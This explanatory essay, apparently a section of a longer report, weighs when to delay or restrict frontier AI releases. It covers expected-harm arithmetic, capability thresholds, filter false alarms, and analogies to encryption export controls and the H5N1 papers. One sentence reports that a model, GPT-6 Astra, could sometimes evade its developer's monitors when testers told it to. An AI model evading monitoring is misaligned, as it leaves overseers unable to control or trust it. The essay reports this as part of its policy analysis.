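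CAISI's later comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models used nine public benchmarks and one internal one. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues that standard tests should come from the market rather than the government, because government testing could slow American developers and help large companies shut out open competitors. The article comes from an AI education company whose students and customers benefit from open models.

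Outside measurements mostly match CAISI's ranking of the models. AISI, which has no duty to promote American technology, also found that the leading Chinese open models trailed the best closed ones at hacking. Political influence seems more likely to affect what CAISI measures and how it announces the results than the scores themselves. Anyone with enough hardware can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the public tests, but nobody outside the government can repeat the NSA's classified tests of an unreleased American model.

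## How much evidence justifies restricting a model

People who decide whether to restrict a model will rarely know for certain that it is dangerous, especially when the best evidence is secret. But a government can reasonably restrict a model that is probably harmless, just as homeowners insure houses that will probably never burn down. How likely the harm has to be depends on how bad it would be and what would be lost by restricting the model.

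### When a delay is worthwhile

Delaying a release is worthwhile if:

chance of harm × size of harm × share the delay prevents > cost of the delay

In an invented example, releasing a model might do 1,000 units of harm. A delay would prevent half of that harm by giving defenders time to repair their software, but society would lose 5 units of benefit. The delay breaks even if the chance of harm is 5 / (1,000 × 0.5), or 1 per cent. An official who puts the chance at 3 per cent should therefore delay the release, even though releasing the model would probably do no harm.

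Two people who agree on how dangerous a model is can still disagree about whether to delay its release. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, the delay might prevent only 5 per cent of the harm, which raises the break-even chance to 10 per cent.

The break-even chance also depends on whether the developer can reverse the release. A developer that hosts its model can cut off access as soon as problems appear. If that would limit the harm to 100 units, the break-even chance is again 10 per cent. With open weights, the harm could still reach the full 1,000 units, so a 1 per cent chance is enough to justify waiting.

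The US government used this kind of reversal in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The model was available again by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter blocked the technique that prompted the order in over 99 per cent of cases. However, suspending a model only helps if someone notices the problem in time.

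A developer can also test a model before deciding. Suppose the chance of harm from an open-weight release is 1 per cent. A test costs 1 unit, detects 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. The developer delays the release only if the test flags the model.

| Choice | Cost of testing and delay | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 10 | 10 |
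| Delay | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Test first | 1.5 | 5.5 | 7 |

Testing is the best choice even though the test misses one dangerous model in ten, and the test is worth about 4 units. It has no value to a developer that would release the model whatever the result.

### Thresholds and "we cannot rule it out"

Developers seldom publish estimates like these. Most use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said stronger precautions apply. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself out of precautions when a product is ready to sell. But tests often don't show clearly whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the company needs a default. It can add precautions only once it has shown that the model has crossed the threshold, or add them unless it can show that the model hasn't. Companies that choose the second, stricter default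 say that they "cannot rule out" the dangerous ability.

Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, though it said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined that the model crossed its threshold for them. The threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out the need for these protections for its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Opus 4 did clearly better on related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before.

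Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate models that check questions and answers and block a narrow range of content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Vetted users could get exemptions. The company also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a large file of weights unnoticed. Acting early gave Anthropic time to practise with the new protections before it was sure it needed them, and it said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

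OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run programs. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rated the model "High" in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on questions about practical virology. It scored higher than any previous OpenAI model on questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, but below the median expert. SecureBio picked ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, and the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven experts each tried the agent for three to five hours and thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory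 experience. They also found that it made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI based the rating partly on how close its previous models already were to the threshold, arguing that several minor improvements could together push a model past it. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the added safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. The post *ChatGPT Agent* objected that OpenAI's standard for securing the model was so weak and vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

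Both decisions were reasonable on the evidence, mainly because the precautions imposed little burden. Neither company withheld its model. If filters prevent half the harm, as the delay did in the earlier example, but impose a burden of 0.5 units instead of 5, the break-even chance falls to 0.1 per cent. Evidence that justifies a filter may therefore be far too weak to justify a ban.

The phrase "cannot rule out" is less useful without a number. Nobody can rule out a one-in-a-million chance, and small trials cannot rule out much larger chances. Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, could not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. A company that says it cannot rule out a dangerous ability might mean a 1 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance, and these call for different responses.

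### Where current models stand

Anthropic now has two biology thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could provide the rare expertise needed to make new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic was much less sure that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 than it had been about earlier models. In September it concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had crossed only CB-1. The company has also revised its definition of CB-2 (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026), so its verdicts on different models may not be directly comparable.

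The current pair came out in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. The company again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

OpenAI's most serious rating concerns hacking. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also paused a large training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

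On 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public and confirmed the Critical rating. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger safeguards against misuse and says the model resists attempts to bypass them much better than its predecessor did. It mentions no Critical rating for biology. Crossing OpenAI's highest cyber threshold therefore led the company to strengthen the model's safeguards, but delayed its release by weeks at most. Whether that response was enough depends on how well the safeguards work, and the same overview reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

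### What counts as "material" uplift

Developers define their thresholds in qualitative terms. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly" assist, OpenAI whether it can "meaningfully" help, and Reflection whether it offers "material" uplift. An outsider cannot tell from these words what test result would meet the threshold.

Anthropic's latest biology assessment placed Mythos 5.2 below the CB-2 threshold. Expert teams had 16 hours to work on research problems with the model, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that matching the results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the results of a similar exercise with Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the verdict but calls such judgements "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number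 would have changed the answer. His question is fair, because the near-doubling of the time saved and the low feasibility scores could each count as significant, and Anthropic had not said in advance which would decide the matter.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its policy suggests.

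California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety policy, which may encourage companies to write vague policies that are hard to break. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a minimum standard for every company. They point out that the same model can currently cross one company's cyber threshold but not another's. OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's policy has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, although the company still tests for hacking ability.

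A model reaches their lowest level for cyberattacks if it can complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, within 100 million tokens. They also require the lower end of the statistical interval for its success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run is not enough. But a single success already puts the lower end above zero, so requiring at least two or three successes would be better.

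Anterola and colleagues also estimate the losses a release would cause, starting from about $500 billion a year in existing losses from cybercrime. They calculate that to keep the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release would give them. This implies that public release would add roughly $67 billion a year in losses. Most of the inputs are the team's own guesses, so the estimate is only illustrative. For biology, they found too little evidence to propose any number. Still, a common test with a published threshold would let outsiders check whether a model had crossed it, which they mostly cannot do now.

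### Waiting for better evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which models improve faster than evidence about their dangers accumulates. For example, by the time the results of Active Site's trial came out, newer models had already overtaken the ones it tested. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

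In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and other prominent computer scientists called for AI policy based on scientific evidence. They worried that governments would otherwise regulate imagined dangers and miss real ones. They wanted more research into marginal risk and more openness from companies.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that setting the standard of proof too high favours inaction. Tobacco and oil companies called for more evidence when delaying regulation was in their interest. The companies that AI rules would restrict hold much of the evidence, and there are no past cases of the worst dangers to study. Casper and colleagues therefore think the first rules should require companies to produce and share evidence.

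The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, since Bommasani's group also wanted governments to require more transparency. They still disagree about what to do until the evidence arrives. The decision rule favours Casper and colleagues where a precaution imposes little burden and a mistake would be irreversible, as with a short delay before publishing weights. It favours waiting where a restriction would be burdensome and a government could easily add it later.

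The rule can also be abused, because anyone can justify a restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. If the possible harm is a billion units, a one-in-100-million chance would justify the delay in the earlier example, and nobody can estimate chances that small. Officials can guard against this by requiring a specific account of who would use the model, how, and what would otherwise stop them. They can also make the restriction expire on a set date unless someone renews it.

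### What false alarms cost

Precautions can make a model less useful even when they work as planned. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to hacking. An earlier version, Fable 5, had passed some of the hardest tasks to a weaker model, and users complained that it had become less intelligent.

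Biologists had a similar problem. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company had evidently concluded that most of the blocks were unnecessary. The remaining blocks still affect people who develop vaccines and antidotes.

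A filter can be worth having even if nearly every request it blocks is harmless. If one blocked request in 10,000 came from a real attacker, and stopping it prevented 1,000 units of harm, each block would prevent 0.1 units on average. The filter would be worthwhile as long as the average honest user lost less than that from being blocked. But the loss is larger for a security engineer trying to repair a flaw quickly or a public health agency responding to an outbreak. Companies can reduce these losses by exempting users they have vetted.

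Vetting gives power to whoever does it. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations, many of them large companies, which left their smaller competitors and most academics without access. A government that approves users could favour its friends or keep a useful capability for its own spies. These harms are hard to include in the formula, and they grow with time, so they count more heavily against a permanent restriction than against a delay of a few months.

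False alarms also make later warnings less believable. A developer that acts whenever the chance of harm reaches 1 per cent will see no harm in about 99 of every 100 borderline cases, even if its estimates are perfect. These cases look like false alarms to the public, and commentators were still bringing up GPT-2 when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview seven years later. Developers could limit this loss of credibility by publishing their probability estimate with each warning. People could then judge them, like weather forecasters, by whether harm follows about as often as predicted.

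### Export controls on encryption

Governments have restricted dual-use knowledge before. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Only products with weak keys were easy to export. These keys were typically 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possibilities. The NSA and the FBI warned that strong encryption would hide the messages of foreign governments, terrorists and criminals.

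The danger was real, but export controls on encryption did little to prevent it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

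Export controls on encryption harmed ordinary users. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke the 40-bit encryption in the export version of a popular web browser in eight days, using idle time on other people's computers. The government relaxed most of the controls on commercial products in January 2000, but in 2015 security researchers found that many websites still supported the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

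Much of the government's evidence was secret. Congress asked the National Research Council to examine the policy, and 13 of the 16 committee members received classified briefings. In 1996 they concluded that the public could debate the matter properly without the secret details, and recommended loosening the controls but not abolishing them.

A "cannot rule it out" standard would have kept the controls indefinitely, because some criminals would always benefit from strong encryption. The decision rule gives a better answer because the controls prevented a smaller share of the harm as foreign products spread, while the harm they caused grew with online shopping and banking.

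Open-weight models can spread as PGP did, but hosted models are easier to control, and training a competitive model costs far more than writing an encryption program. Encryption is mainly a defence, and its spread made it harder for governments to listen in, whereas a model that finds and exploits software flaws can do damage directly. A year's delay may also separate two very different generations of AI models, while an encryption program's abilities stay the same over that time.

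### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught H5N1 had died. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

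The board had no evidence that anyone planned to misuse the research. Nobody knew whether the altered viruses would spread between people, and the true death rate might have been lower than reported, since doctors could have missed mild cases. The board acted because a pandemic could be catastrophic and publication could not be undone. Other scientists argued that the details would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

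In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the omitted details only to scientists who needed them. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June, after the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence.

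There is no known case of anyone misusing the papers. This is weak evidence that publication was safe, because such an attack would be rare and very few people could have attempted one. Requiring proof of danger would have meant publishing at once, and the papers would probably never have been published if they had first had to be proven safe. The delay of about six months was a reasonable compromise. It did little harm, and the board learned enough during it to change its mind, though its experts still split 12 to 6 on the same information.

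The attempt to share the details selectively failed, but selective sharing is easier with hosted models. A company can give vetted scientists a version with fewer restrictions and monitor how they use it. It can also block answers and close accounts. Nobody has that control over a published paper. But a paper describes one piece of work, mostly to people who already have the skill to repeat it, whereas a model can answer follow-up questions on thousands of subjects from people without that skill. The board could also read both papers in full before it voted. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so a decision to release one depends on tests of a small part of what it can do.
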